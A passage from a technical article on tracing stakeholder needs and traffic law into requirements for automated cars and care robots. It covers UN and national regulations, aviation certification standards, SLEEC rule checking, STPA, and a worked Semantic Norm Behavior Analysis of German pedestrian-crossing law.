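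The rules also cover the sources of requirements, including traffic law. Manufacturers of automated driving systems must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The UN standard for driver assistance is less strict. According to the explanatory text for those systems on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, following every country's traffic rules might not be fully achievable, and the driver's continued involvement compensates for this. An automated driving system has no driver to compensate, so its developers must identify and interpret the traffic rules that apply.

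A separate guidance and interpretation document explains, with examples, how a manufacturer should show that it has done this. It adds no new obligations. A version dated November 13, 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), covers the evidence for each group of requirements. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

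Some of the proposals for this guidance address the links that tend to be missing. The regulation requires safety at least at the level of a "competent and careful human driver", which is as open to interpretation as "moderate speed" in a traffic code. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply that level, taking national differences into account. The proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), accepts approaches such as comparing the system with a model of a reference driver or defining how such a driver would behave. Another proposal encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose the scenarios they test and how many to test. Both would put a manufacturer's interpretation on record, where an assessor could question it. However, both would be advice, so a manufacturer could ignore them without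 breaking a rule.

Someone also has to decide whose needs count. In May 2026 the organization Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviors in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the decision to a later meeting. The definition sets the scope of every requirement that refers to other road users, so a developer could trace such a requirement perfectly and still miss whatever the definition leaves out.

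Regulation No. 185 itself has tracing problems. In September 2026 the United Kingdom compared the requirements in sections 6 and 7 with the assessment provisions in section 8. Its paper, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), reports requirements that no specific provision covers and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. An authority working through section 8 could therefore miss a requirement, and a manufacturer could fail a check without having broken any stated requirement. In the paper, the United Kingdom also asks whether to keep, align, simplify or remove section 8, or merge it into other sections. Many governments and companies had reviewed this text for years, so it is not surprising that developers lose track of links in specifications that are far longer and change more often. The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with the final proposals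 due by January 2029.

### European, British and national law

The EU had its own rules for fully automated vehicles before the UN finished. Regulation 2022/1426 requires compliance with traffic rules and sets performance requirements and tests, but according to its fifth recital (EUR-Lex), these are not enough for such complex systems. Manufacturers must therefore also provide documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. The approval authority assesses the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management system. An interpretation document from the European Commission (2025) explains how to meet the requirements and provide evidence of compliance. Tracing again runs from a requirement in the regulation down to the manufacturer's proof.

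Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts closer to stakeholder needs. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a human controlling or monitoring it. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so Parliament accepted that a car may occasionally break a rule. How low the risk must be is a value judgment, and the government must guide it by publishing a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Ministers must first consult organizations that represent road users, the industry and the cause of road safety.

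The Act is unusual because it obliges the state to collect needs from people outside the vehicle. A developer could cite the published principles as a source instead of guessing what the public tolerates. But principles for all roads and vehicles have to be general, so the developer still has to work out what they imply at a particular crossing. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

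China has proposed breaking down the law in much finer detail. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* summarizes a Chinese method that divides driving into 12 core tasks and checks compliance with traffic rules against 398 criteria, using simulation, closed sites and public roads. With such a catalog, the testers do much of the interpreting, and every developer works from the same reading of the law. But developers may design for the 398 criteria, and a duty missing from the catalog could then be missing from every developer's specification.

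The United States has no comparable approval step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes when it finds a defect, as it did with Waymo. On July 31, 2026, the agency invited comments, due by July 31, 2027, on topics for updating its voluntary guidance. The possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and compliance with the laws of multiple jurisdictions, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. These topics closely match the Waymo incidents. Even when finished, the guidance would not require companies to keep the kind of records that NHTSA demanded from Waymo after the fact. The global regulation could create binding duties if NHTSA incorporates it. Canada, which signed the same treaty, must develop national rules that include all or part of the text, according to Transport Canada's *United Nations Global Technical Regulation automated driving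 systems*, published before the vote.

### Aviation and shipping

Aircraft certification authorities have required complete tracing for much longer. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, appeared in 2011 and replaced a version from 1992. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarizes its requirements for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Developers must link system requirements to high-level software requirements, high-level requirements to low-level ones, and low-level requirements to source code, with every link traceable in both directions. They must also link requirements to tests. Code that serves no requirement counts as a finding against the applicant, even if it works correctly. The evidence must withstand review by someone other than the person who produced it.

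DO-178C also covers requirements that have no parent, which it calls derived requirements. For example, software engineers may decide to reject sensor readings outside a certain range, although no system requirement mentions this. They must explain why the requirement exists and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Waymo's feature for making way for buses might have benefited from such a rule if it began as an engineer's idea, because someone with a view of the whole vehicle would have had to consider it.

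This chain is strict, but it begins at the system requirements, which DO-178C takes as given. Other aviation standards govern how engineers write them. Engineers can therefore trace a wrong system requirement through every level without finding a missing link. Tesla deliberately specified its rolling stop, so code for it would not have counted as extraneous. Zietsman also reports that aviation experts consider this form of tracing unworkable for learned components, whose connection to their requirements is statistical.

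Specialists from industry, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration developed the Overarching Properties as a more general basis for approving airborne systems. There are only three of them, and an applicant has to argue that the system possesses each one:

- Intent: the behavior that developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior.
- Correctness: the implementation does what that definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
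- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The desired behavior consists of the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, so an argument for intent has to trace the defined behavior back to them. The rolling stop could have satisfied correctness but would have failed intent, unless Tesla had persuaded someone that impatient drivers' wishes outweigh the requirement to stop at a stop sign. Uber's test car would also have failed intent, because its defined behavior was incomplete: it did not cover pedestrians away from crosswalks. The properties do not specify how an applicant should discover the desired behavior or which stakeholders to ask, and it is very hard to argue that a definition is complete for a busy street. They have not replaced DO-178C in ordinary certification.

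Rules for autonomous ships are at an earlier stage. The International Maritime Organization scheduled a non-mandatory code for adoption in May 2026 and aims to have a mandatory one in force in January 2032. The code derives the functions a ship must be able to perform from goals, which gives developers a source to cite for each function. Collision rules at sea will be harder to trace because they hold crews responsible for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", and no document lists what that practice includes.

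### Firmer below the requirement than above it

Comparing these duties on either side of the requirement gives a rough test of where the rules are strict.

| Instrument | Links above the requirement | Links below the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Safety requirements lead back to a hazard | To design and verification, at every level |
| ISO 21448 | Specification must be traceable, with no method for choosing behavior | From insufficiencies to changes and validation evidence |
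| UL 4600 | Lists of topics to consider, with reasons for important omissions | From each claim to evidence |
| IEEE 2846 | Assumptions about other road users, with values left open | Into the developer's safety model |
| UN rules | Traffic rules and a careful human driver as yardsticks | From the safety case to tests and data from service |
| UK Act | Legality, and safety principles issued after consultation | Left to later regulations and the approval process |
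| DO-178C | To system requirements, with a review of derived ones | To code and tests, in both directions |
| Overarching Properties | From defined behavior to what stakeholders want | From implementation to defined behavior |

The claim that rules are firmer below the requirement holds best for ISO 26262 and DO-178C, which specify the links item by item. It holds less well for the newer instruments, since the UN rules and the British Act both require behavior to satisfy something outside the specification, and the Overarching Properties treat the two halves of the chain as equally important. However, these texts have weaker requirements for records. An engineer who has to show compliance with traffic rules knows the source and the result, but has much more freedom over how to document the reasoning in between than an engineer linking code to requirements under DO-178C.

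There are good reasons for that freedom. Traffic law differs between countries, so a global regulation can hardly dictate how to read section 26 of the German traffic code. A program can check whether every requirement has a test, but a lawyer and an engineer have to agree on whether a requirement is a fair reading of a statute. Prescribing one method now might also lock in an immature one.

The drawback is that two manufacturers could make different assumptions about a pedestrian waiting near a German crossing. One might assume that anyone near the crossing intends to use it, and the other that only someone facing the road does. Each could have tested its cars thoroughly against its own assumption. An authority that received both safety cases could ask which assumption the law supports only if each manufacturer had written its assumption down.

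## Collecting needs and turning them into requirements

Developers first gather the sources that apply to the system, split them into single obligations, and mark the words that someone will have to interpret. Much of this work is finding where the sources leave developers to make assumptions. The resulting list gives each obligation with its conditions, exceptions, and source.

The traffic code is the obvious source of requirements for a car, but it contains only part of the law. *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms* (Sasdelli, Steffes and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of legal source: legislation, court decisions, private agreements such as contracts, custom, and the opinions of legal scholars. A care robot has no equivalent of a traffic code. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues,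 2026) uses the example of ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta and calls for help after a fall. The sources for ALMI range from UNESCO's and the OECD's AI principles to European data protection law and guidance from England's care regulator.

### One provision taken apart

Section 6 of the German traffic code covers driving past something that blocks the lane. A driver who wants to pass a narrowing, an obstacle or a stationary vehicle on the left must let oncoming vehicles through, unless traffic signs settle priority differently. A driver who has to pull out must also watch the traffic behind, and must signal both when pulling out and when moving back in. These duties belong in separate entries because a car can meet one and break another. The entry for the first might look like this:

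| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Any driver, including an automated driving system |
| When? | On wanting to pass a narrowing, an obstacle or a stationary vehicle on the left |
| What must they do? | Let oncoming vehicles through |
| With which exceptions? | Traffic signs that settle priority differently |
| Which words need interpretation? | "Obstacle", "stationary", and how near an oncoming vehicle has to be |

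The last row takes the most work. Sasdelli and colleagues imagine an unidentified object blocking part of an automated car's lane on a road with a solid center line. The rule for that line forbids drivers to cross or straddle it, so developers working only from the written rules would make the car wait behind the object. But German courts let a driver cross the line to pass an obstacle under section 6, although neither provision mentions this exception. Passing a moving vehicle, or one that has stopped because of traffic, counts as overtaking under section 5, so the exception does not apply and the car must stay on its side of the line.

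Section 6 also sets no minimum distance from the obstacle. According to the court decisions and commentaries that Sasdelli and colleagues reviewed, one meter is usually enough. A driver passing a bus or a garbage truck should either go slowly enough to stop quickly or leave a larger gap, such as 1.8 to 2 meters. On a very narrow road, 50 centimeters may be enough. These sources do not cover parked delivery trucks, but Sasdelli and colleagues suggest treating them like garbage trucks, since people may step into the road from either. This is sensible, but the entry should record it as an analogy instead of citing a court. Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, a method based on German legal practice, divides this kind of interpretation into four steps.

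### Structured English for road rules

Developers need to write the separated duties in a form that lawyers can check and programs can process. *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road* (Irvine, Bruto da Costa et al., 2023) proposes a restricted form of English in which each rule gives a cause after IF, an effect after MUST or MUST NOT, and any exceptions after UNLESS. For example, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic restricts overtaking a vehicle that is approaching a pedestrian crossing. In the restricted form, the cause is a crossing ahead of the vehicle in front, the effect is a ban on overtaking, and the exception is overtaking slowly enough to stop immediately. The terms come from standard vocabularies that developers also use to describe operational design domains and test scenarios, so a program could find the scenarios in which a rule applies.

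Irvine and colleagues tried the language on four rules and printed the original wording with each new version so that readers can compare them. One new version changes the rule. Rule 236 of the UK Highway Code bans fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced. The structured version applies the ban only when fog is present, so it would allow fog lights on a clear night. It also requires drivers to turn the lights on in thick fog, where the original only lifts the ban. Engineers who received only the structured version could test a car thoroughly against it without noticing that the rule had changed.

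The rewriting can also obscure whether a rule is legally binding. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which describes a similar attempt to write the Highway Code's junction rules for both people and machines, explains that rules with the word MUST rest on statutes, while most of the others describe how a good driver behaves. Irvine and colleagues' language offers only MUST and MUST NOT, so the code's advice that drivers "should" make sure the road is clear before overtaking becomes an obligation. A manufacturer may well want its cars to treat such advice as binding, but if the advice conflicts with another rule, engineers need to know which of the two is law.

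### A normal form for lawyers and engineers

Sasdelli and colleagues' method is meant for an earlier stage, when lawyers and engineers still have to agree on what a norm requires. Their normal form describes a norm by the conditions under which a maneuver violates it:

V ⇐ O ∧ R ∧ S ∧ T

A maneuver violates the norm (V) if the action (O), the place (R), the person acting (S) and the time (T) all fall within the norm's scope. For a 30 km/h limit that applies to everyone at all times, S and T are always true, R is true on roads with that limit, and O is true if the car goes faster than 30 km/h. For section 6, O is true if the car impedes oncoming traffic or passes too close to the obstacle. Lawyers can start with a phrase such as "impedes oncoming traffic", and engineers can later define that phrase using quantities the car can measure, without changing the other three conditions.

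Developers can also draw the norms as a diagram, for example with actions on one axis and roads on the other. A prohibition is a red area, a permission is a yellow one, and a planned maneuver is a point. In the diagram for the solid line, passing an obstacle is a yellow area inside the red one. The formula bans every maneuver that crosses the line except passing an obstacle, so it merges two sources, a traffic sign and a series of court decisions, into one condition. The diagram shows the prohibition and the permission separately, so developers can label each with its source. They would have to add those labels themselves, since neither the formula nor the diagram has a set place for them.

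### Duties attached to stretches of road

A planner also has to know where each duty applies. Lippert, Glatzki and Winner (2022), in *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving*, attach duties to a map. They divide the roads into pieces, usually sections of a lane, within which the legal limits on behavior stay the same. Four attributes describe each piece:

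- Speed: the maximum and any minimum, with conditions such as time of day.
- Boundary: whether a vehicle may cross each edge of the piece, and on what condition.
- Reservation: which road users have priority there, and where they may come from.
- Overtake: whether a vehicle may overtake.

In *Capability-Based Routes for Development, Testing and Operation of Safe Automated Vehicles*, Lippert and Winner derive requirements from the sequence of pieces along a route. One such piece is a right turn at a T-junction with a stop sign in Darmstadt. The speed limit is 30 km/h, a vehicle must stop before entering the piece, motor vehicles and cyclists from two directions have priority, and overtaking is allowed. Here the car must stop, give way, and show other road users that it is doing so.

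The method reveals similarities between places that look different. Lippert and colleagues compare a turn into a side street with a marked crosswalk on a straight road. In both, the car must give way to pedestrians and may enter only if it can get through without stopping in traffic. Engineers could therefore reuse some of the tests. However, these duties come from different traffic rules, and the map description deliberately merges them. If the law on crosswalks changed, developers would need to know which pieces of road have duties based on that law, but the elements that Lippert and colleagues list do not include a legal source.

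The description covers only duties that arise from fixed surroundings, so it leaves out the general duty to avoid collisions, as well as limits due to weather or poor visibility. A school bus is not fixed either, so a complete map of Austin would not contain the duty to stop for one. Lippert and Winner also found the four attributes too coarse for deciding whether a car can handle a junction, because two junctions with identical duties may differ in their angles or in what a wall hides from view. They add this geometry to the requirements so that a route planner can avoid turns the car has not been proven able to make.

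### Needs that no statute contains

Much of what people expect from a care robot does not come from the law. Townsend, Paterson and Arvind (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, introduced a process for turning such expectations into SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. As Calinescu and colleagues describe it, ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others start with a principle, such as respect for a person's autonomy. They choose a proxy the robot can act on, such as asking whether the person agrees. They then match the proxy to one of the robot's abilities, in this case speech recognition, and write a rule.

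The rules have the form "when, then, unless". For instance, when it is mealtime, the ALMI robot must tell the user within ten minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case it reminds them later. SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to circumstances and do not set its overall goals, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out. Two of ALMI's rules concern emergencies:

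- When the smoke detector sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree. In that case, do not call for four minutes.

The rules can conflict, though each seems reasonable on its own. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke detector sounds a minute later, the first rule requires a call within two minutes, while the second forbids one for another three.

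The second rule has another fault. An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the robot could never call for help for the people who need it most. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by applying the ban on calling without consent only when the person is responsive. The robot therefore needs a way to tell whether the person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. The need led to a requirement that exposed this missing capability, and the links between the three show why the robot has it.

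To resolve the conflict over the smoke alarm, they shorten the ban on calling to one minute. The robot can then always call within two minutes of the alarm, so the rules no longer contradict each other. But it may still have to wait up to a minute to report a fire because someone refused help for a fall. After that minute, it may also call despite the person's refusal, which the ban was meant to respect. Letting the alarm override the refusal would serve both needs better. Calinescu and colleagues' account of the robot's controls does give the alarm priority, but the revised rule contains no such exception, so this behavior can't be traced back to a rule.

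### Checking a set of rules

Nobody can reliably find such problems by reading dozens of rules. A toolkit by Getir Yaman and colleagues, which Calinescu and colleagues summarize, compares rules in pairs. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other. The toolkit can also check a model of the robot against the rules. In one example, it produced a sequence of events in which the robot missed the four-minute limit because it finished fetching ingredients before dealing with a fall.

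Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) check the whole set of rules at once in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logic and searches for a sequence of events that would satisfy or break them. This lets it find redundancies that involve several rules. For example, one rule for a robot that dresses patients requires it to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the patient is underdressed. This rule is redundant because two others require the robot to send a signal on the same request, with the same exception, and to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal.

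Deleting a redundant rule may still be a mistake. If a lawyer took the 30-minute rule from a statute and an engineer chose the 20 minutes for convenience, a later engineer might extend the 20 minutes to 40 without knowing about the legal limit. Developers who remove a redundant rule should at least record its source with the rules that remain.

Feng and colleagues tested the tool on nine case studies with 233 rules, including rules for care robots, a hospital triage system and automated cars that make way for emergency vehicles. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules in small groups, and reviewed and agreed on them by hand before using the tool. The analysis took less than a minute per case study and turned up these problems:

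| Problem | Genuine cases |
|---|---|
| Rules that conflict in particular situations | 20 |
| Redundant rules | 8 |
| Rules that prevent the system from doing its job | 2 |
| Undesirable behavior that the rules fail to prevent | 38 |

The rows add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The rule writers rejected another six warnings as spurious. The 20 conflicts are the most impressive result, because the writers had missed them in their own review. Each involved two or three rules and arose only under a narrow combination of circumstances. Waymo's two requirements for school buses conflicted in a similar way. The closest match to that case is the rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which contained four such conflicts.

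Most of the problems were gaps, and about 60% of the repairs added a rule. But the tool can find gaps only by comparing the rules with a list of undesirable behaviors that people supply, so it would miss any behavior that nobody listed, such as a car ignoring pedestrians outside crosswalks.

The evidence is also limited because the rule writers co-authored the paper, though they did not help develop the tool, and because there was no comparison group working without it. Building and evaluating the case studies took about 140 hours, or 36 minutes per rule. That is practical for a care robot with 30 rules, but much less so for a car with thousands. The writers said they would have liked to use the tool while drafting. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a version in which rule writers can write and check rules in the same program, but reports only a preliminary study with eight people.

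### Requirements that trace to a loss

Developers can also start from what people want to prevent. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, begins with the losses that stakeholders consider unacceptable. Analysts identify hazards, meaning system states that could lead to those losses, and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each control action, they ask whether it could be hazardous to omit it, to perform it, to perform it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for ways each unsafe action could occur and write requirements to prevent it.

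One example is a car receiving remote assistance at a stopped school bus, though the January incident in Austin makes this case easier to analyze than a new one would be. The loss is an injury to a child, and the hazard is a car moving past the bus while children may be crossing. One control action is the remote assistant's answer that the bus is not showing its signals, which releases the car. This answer is unsafe if the signals are on, or if it was correct when given but arrives after the bus driver has turned them on. Analysts might therefore require the car to stay put while its own cameras show an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers, and to ignore any answer more than a few seconds old.

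Both requirements trace back to an unsafe action, then to the hazard and the loss. Splitting the Texas statute into obligations probably would not have produced either one, because the duty to remain stopped does not depend on how a car decides to move.

Hazard analysis is especially useful where few rules exist. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where GPS does not work. The hazards the engineers identified included hitting the mine's infrastructure and, at worst, causing an explosion. They derived safety requirements from these hazards and concentrated on making the drone retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as losing its signal.

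The results depend on which losses people name at the start. An analysis that lists only injuries and damage will not produce a requirement to let pedestrians cross without a long wait, even if pedestrians care about that.

### Where the collection goes wrong

An incomplete set of sources can look complete, because a developer who never consults the court decisions on section 6 could still trace every requirement to a statute. An engineer who checks only that every requirement has a source would not notice the missing exception, though a lawyer might.

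The people who bear the consequences are often absent too. Feng and colleagues' rule writers were all professionals, and just two people wrote the 19 rules for automated cars and emergency vehicles. Potential users and their caretakers at an Alzheimer's center in Barcelona helped define the ALMI robot's tasks, which is more involvement than is usual in such projects. But helping choose a cooking task is different from deciding how long a robot should respect a refusal of help. People with mild cognitive impairment may have strong views on that decision, and an ethicist's idea of autonomy cannot simply replace those views.

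Consulting more people brings more disagreement. The tools find contradictions between rules, but they cannot settle whether privacy or safety should matter more, or detect that a lawyer and a nurse accepted the same rule for incompatible reasons. Calinescu and colleagues call for better ways to deliberate, including criteria for when a set of rules is sufficient. They also accept that a project may have to end if stakeholders cannot agree. That position is admirable, but a company that has already built the robot seems unlikely to adopt it. A more modest safeguard is to record the losing argument with the rule.

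Restructuring laws written for human drivers does not by itself remove vague phrases such as "when it is safe to do so". Irvine and colleagues' language can express "be aware that the road is slippery", but they concede that nobody can verify a system's awareness. Vague words are even harder to handle inside exceptions. A review in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) found that none of the earlier studies it covered had addressed that combination, including one that tested its method on 23 UK road rules. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose using fuzzy logic for SLEEC rules so that a condition can be partly true, though someone still has to choose how true it must be before the robot acts.

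Other rules describe actions that only a person needs to perform. Irvine and colleagues list checking the blind spot as an example. A car with sensors on all sides does not need to do a shoulder check, but the rule's purpose is to avoid moving into someone the driver has not seen, and that still applies when the sensors are dirty or a truck is blocking their view. If developers dropped the rule as irrelevant instead of tracing it to its purpose, they would lose that requirement.

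## Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis applied to a pedestrian crossing

Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, which Salem and colleagues published in 2024, is a method for determining from a list of obligations which maneuver a car should perform on a particular street. Developers interpret a provision for a specific scenario, write the interpretation as rules, and use a program to work out which maneuver the rules require. They record their assumptions as they go. The published example is based on section 26 of the German traffic code and is small enough to check rule by rule.

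The method came out of VVMethods, a publicly funded German project on verifying and validating automated cars in cities. Its researchers had already developed the Phenomenon-Signal Model to get from rules to maneuvers, but they still needed a systematic way to get from laws to rules.

### The Phenomenon-Signal Model

In *Phenomenon-Signal Model*, Beck, Salem and colleagues (2022) asked what information a car must receive and understand to act safely and lawfully. In their model, sensors measure properties such as position, size and movement, which serve as indicators. When all the indicators that define a fact are present, the car can recognize that fact, such as a cyclist being on the crossing. Rules then connect facts to actions. A measurement becomes a signal only for a receiver with the right prior knowledge. For example, a light turning yellow warns only drivers who know what yellow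 means.

Beck and colleagues use the example of a car and a cyclist approaching the same pedestrian crossing. They divide the junction into zones and write rules for which zones the car can see into, how each road user moves, and when the car must stop. They also count two objects in the same zone as a collision. They then apply every rule that fits the starting positions, and repeat this with the results until no more rules apply. This produces a graph of how the scene can unfold. Every path to braking passes through a point where the car detects something and recognizes a fact, while the two paths to a collision involve no detection. Tracing a braking path backward shows which abilities the car needs, such as detecting a cyclist on the crossing from the zone in front of it.

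The rule that makes the car stop for the cyclist is labeled "StVO Rule", after the German traffic code. But section 26 gives priority at crossings to pedestrians and people in wheelchairs, and doesn't mention cyclists. The car should still brake, since it must not hit anyone, but that duty doesn't come from section 26. Beck and colleagues state that they simplified the traffic rules somewhat, but the label has no section number, so readers have to search the code to find out what they simplified. Salem and colleagues identify the same weakness in general terms, noting that the model offers no guidance on deriving its facts and rules traceably from stakeholder needs.

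### Norms first, then one scenario at a time

Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis adds the missing step from stakeholder needs to stakeholder requirements. It starts from norm behavior, which is one of the needs, and derives target behavior for one scenario at a time as part of the requirements.

*Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Salem, Haber and colleagues, 2022), which presents the first version of the method, illustrates the difference with a solid lane marking. The norm is that vehicles do not cross it. If something blocks the car's lane and the next lane is free, developers might decide that the car should cross anyway, and justify this by the necessity defense in section 16 of Germany's act on regulatory offenses. Sasdelli and colleagues arrived at the same maneuver through court decisions on passing obstacles under section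 6 of the traffic code instead.

The choice of source matters even though the maneuver is the same. Necessity requires a present danger that the driver cannot avert in another way, so it would hardly excuse a car that crosses the line to save its passengers a wait, but the court decisions might. Anyone who later extends the maneuver to new situations needs to know which source the developers relied on.

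The method itself has three steps:

1. Developers choose and analyze their knowledge sources. They need sources that contain norms, such as the traffic code, and sources that explain how to interpret them, such as legal commentaries. Court decisions can serve as both.
2. They describe the relevant objects and relations in a formal model, and write rules that derive maneuvers from it. They usually have to go back and forth between the two, because writing a rule tends to reveal a concept that the model lacks.
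3. A reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions, applies the rules and checks them for contradictions. Experts then judge whether the resulting maneuver is right.

If the maneuver is wrong, the developers find the error and correct it. They may have to rewrite a rule, add a concept to the model, or return to the sources because they misread one or left one out.

### Section 26 in four legal steps

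For the first step, Salem and colleagues borrow the format German lawyers use to write an opinion on a case. They analyze the scenario in place of a case, going through premise, definition, subsumption and result.

The premise states the question neutrally and without side issues. Lawyers normally phrase it so that the answer is yes or no, but Salem and colleagues leave it open because they want to discover which facts matter. They ask which duties section 26 imposes on the driver in two scenarios. In scenario A, a car approaches a marked crossing at a T-junction while a pedestrian is about to walk straight onto it. In scenario B, the pedestrian crosses the road between the car and the marked crossing.

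In the definition step, Salem and colleagues collect the relevant provisions and the conditions under which each creates a duty. For the pedestrian crossing, these are section 26, which creates a duty toward pedestrians who foreseeably intend to cross, and the administrative guideline, under which the painted lines (sign 293) are obligatory and the blue sign (sign 350) is an additional indication. They found this step the most helpful for cooperation between lawyers and engineers. Both need the same facts, lawyers to decide whether a provision applies and engineers to connect objects on the street with maneuvers.

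The subsumption applies these general statements to the scenario. Signs 293 and 350 mark a pedestrian crossing. Both are present, so there is a crossing. A pedestrian is near it, and Salem and colleagues assume this signals an intention to cross. The car is also near the crossing, so it must stop.

According to the analysis, the driver in both scenarios must approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary to let the pedestrian cross. This assumes that the road is in a built-up area and that the pedestrian's intention to cross is noticeable.

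The premise covers only section 26, so the analysis cannot return any other duty. This narrow scope suits a demonstration but becomes a problem in scenario B.

Salem and colleagues promise that when a car breaks a rule, people can find and challenge the assumptions behind its behavior. They do not claim that the procedure guarantees legal compliance, and they acknowledge that legal scholars do not generally accept the formalization of law. A manufacturer might also need to identify these assumptions in court, since German and European product liability law covers design defects. If a car's behavior follows from a questionable reading of section 26, the manufacturer will have to explain that reading.

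### Two ontologies and four rules

In computer science, an ontology is a formal vocabulary for a subject. It lists the kinds of things in that subject and how they relate, in a form that people and programs interpret in the same way. An ontology for roads might include the fact that a lane is part of a road. Given a suitable rule, a program can then conclude that a car in the lane is on the road. Even facts this obvious must be written down before a program can use them.

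Salem and colleagues use two ontologies. The operational domain ontology describes the street in layers, with lanes in the first, traffic signs in the second, and road users in the fourth. It separates qualitative features from numbers, so developers can state that a lane widens evenly before they decide where it starts and how wide it gets.

The behavior specification ontology contains maneuvers, facts, the car's mission and the knowledge sources, and lets developers link a maneuver to the source that justifies it. It also contains a grid of twelve zones centered on the car. The grid connects the two models because developers place each object in a zone and the rules refer to the zones.

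The four published rules amount to the following:

1. If sign 293 is in the second zone straight ahead of the car, the car has captured the sign.
2. If the car has captured signs 293 and 350 and is near the crossing, there is a valid pedestrian crossing.
3. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If a pedestrian intends to cross, the car keeps its lane and stops.

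Salem and colleagues write them in the Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL), where the fourth rule looks like this:

```
PedestrianCrossingIntention(?f1) ^ fact_applies(?f1,true)
 ^ KeepLane_Stop(?m) -> maneuver_applies(?m,true)
```

A question mark introduces a variable, the caret means "and", and the arrow separates the conditions from the conclusion. The rule means that if f1 is a crossing intention that applies, and m is the maneuver of keeping the lane and stopping, then m applies.

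In scenario A, each rule supplies a condition for the next. The signs establish a valid crossing, the crossing and the pedestrian's position indicate an intention to cross, and that intention requires the vehicle to stop. Salem and colleagues report that the reasoner infers that stopping is the only compliant maneuver, which agrees with the legal analysis.

The analysis and the rules agree less well in the details. The definition requires only the painted lines, but rule 2 also requires the blue sign. If a storm has knocked the sign over, rule 2 doesn't apply and the four rules don't require the car to stop, although pedestrians may still have priority. The rules also omit the duty to approach at moderate speed, and the example has only two maneuvers, stopping and continuing at the desired speed. The published list is only a subset, so a missing rule may exist elsewhere, but that doesn't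 explain the extra condition in rule 2.

Another gap concerns people in wheelchairs. The 2022 version has a similar set of rules, which Salem and colleagues first wrote in ordinary German. Under one of these rules, a "person" waiting beside the crossing intends to use it, but the formal version replaces "person" with "pedestrian". Unless the ontology classifies wheelchair users as pedestrians, the car would not have to stop for them, even though section 26 names them.

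These discrepancies do little harm in a demonstration, and they show an advantage of the method. Someone with only the formal rules could not see that rule 2 is stricter than the law or that the rules leave out a group of people. With the legal analysis next to the rules, anyone can compare them line by line. But a person has to compare them, since the reasoner processes only the formal part.

### Scenario B: the pedestrian beside the crossing

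In scenario B, Salem and colleagues apply the same rules to a pedestrian standing on the sidewalk between the car and the crossing. This zone does not count as near the crossing, so rule 3 does not apply and the model contains no crossing intention. They report that the car is then supposed to keep its lane and desired speed, which leads to contact with the pedestrian. They inferred this from the scenario and did not simulate it.

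The rules contain no contradiction, so they pass the consistency check even though the specified behavior injures someone. An expert has to notice that the outcome is wrong. The recorded chain then makes the cause easy to find. The car does not stop because there is no crossing intention, which rule 3 infers from the pedestrian's position. The legal analysis lists that inference as an assumption, so developers know it was their own choice and they can change it without contradicting section 26.

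The subsumption, however, describes the pedestrian as near the crossing in both scenarios and concludes that the car must stop in both. The difference between them arose only when the developers translated "near" into zones, so the lawyers' reading may have been fine and the zone grid too narrow. To fix the problem, a developer who blames the grid would widen the area that counts as near, whereas one who blames the assumption would look for better evidence of intention.

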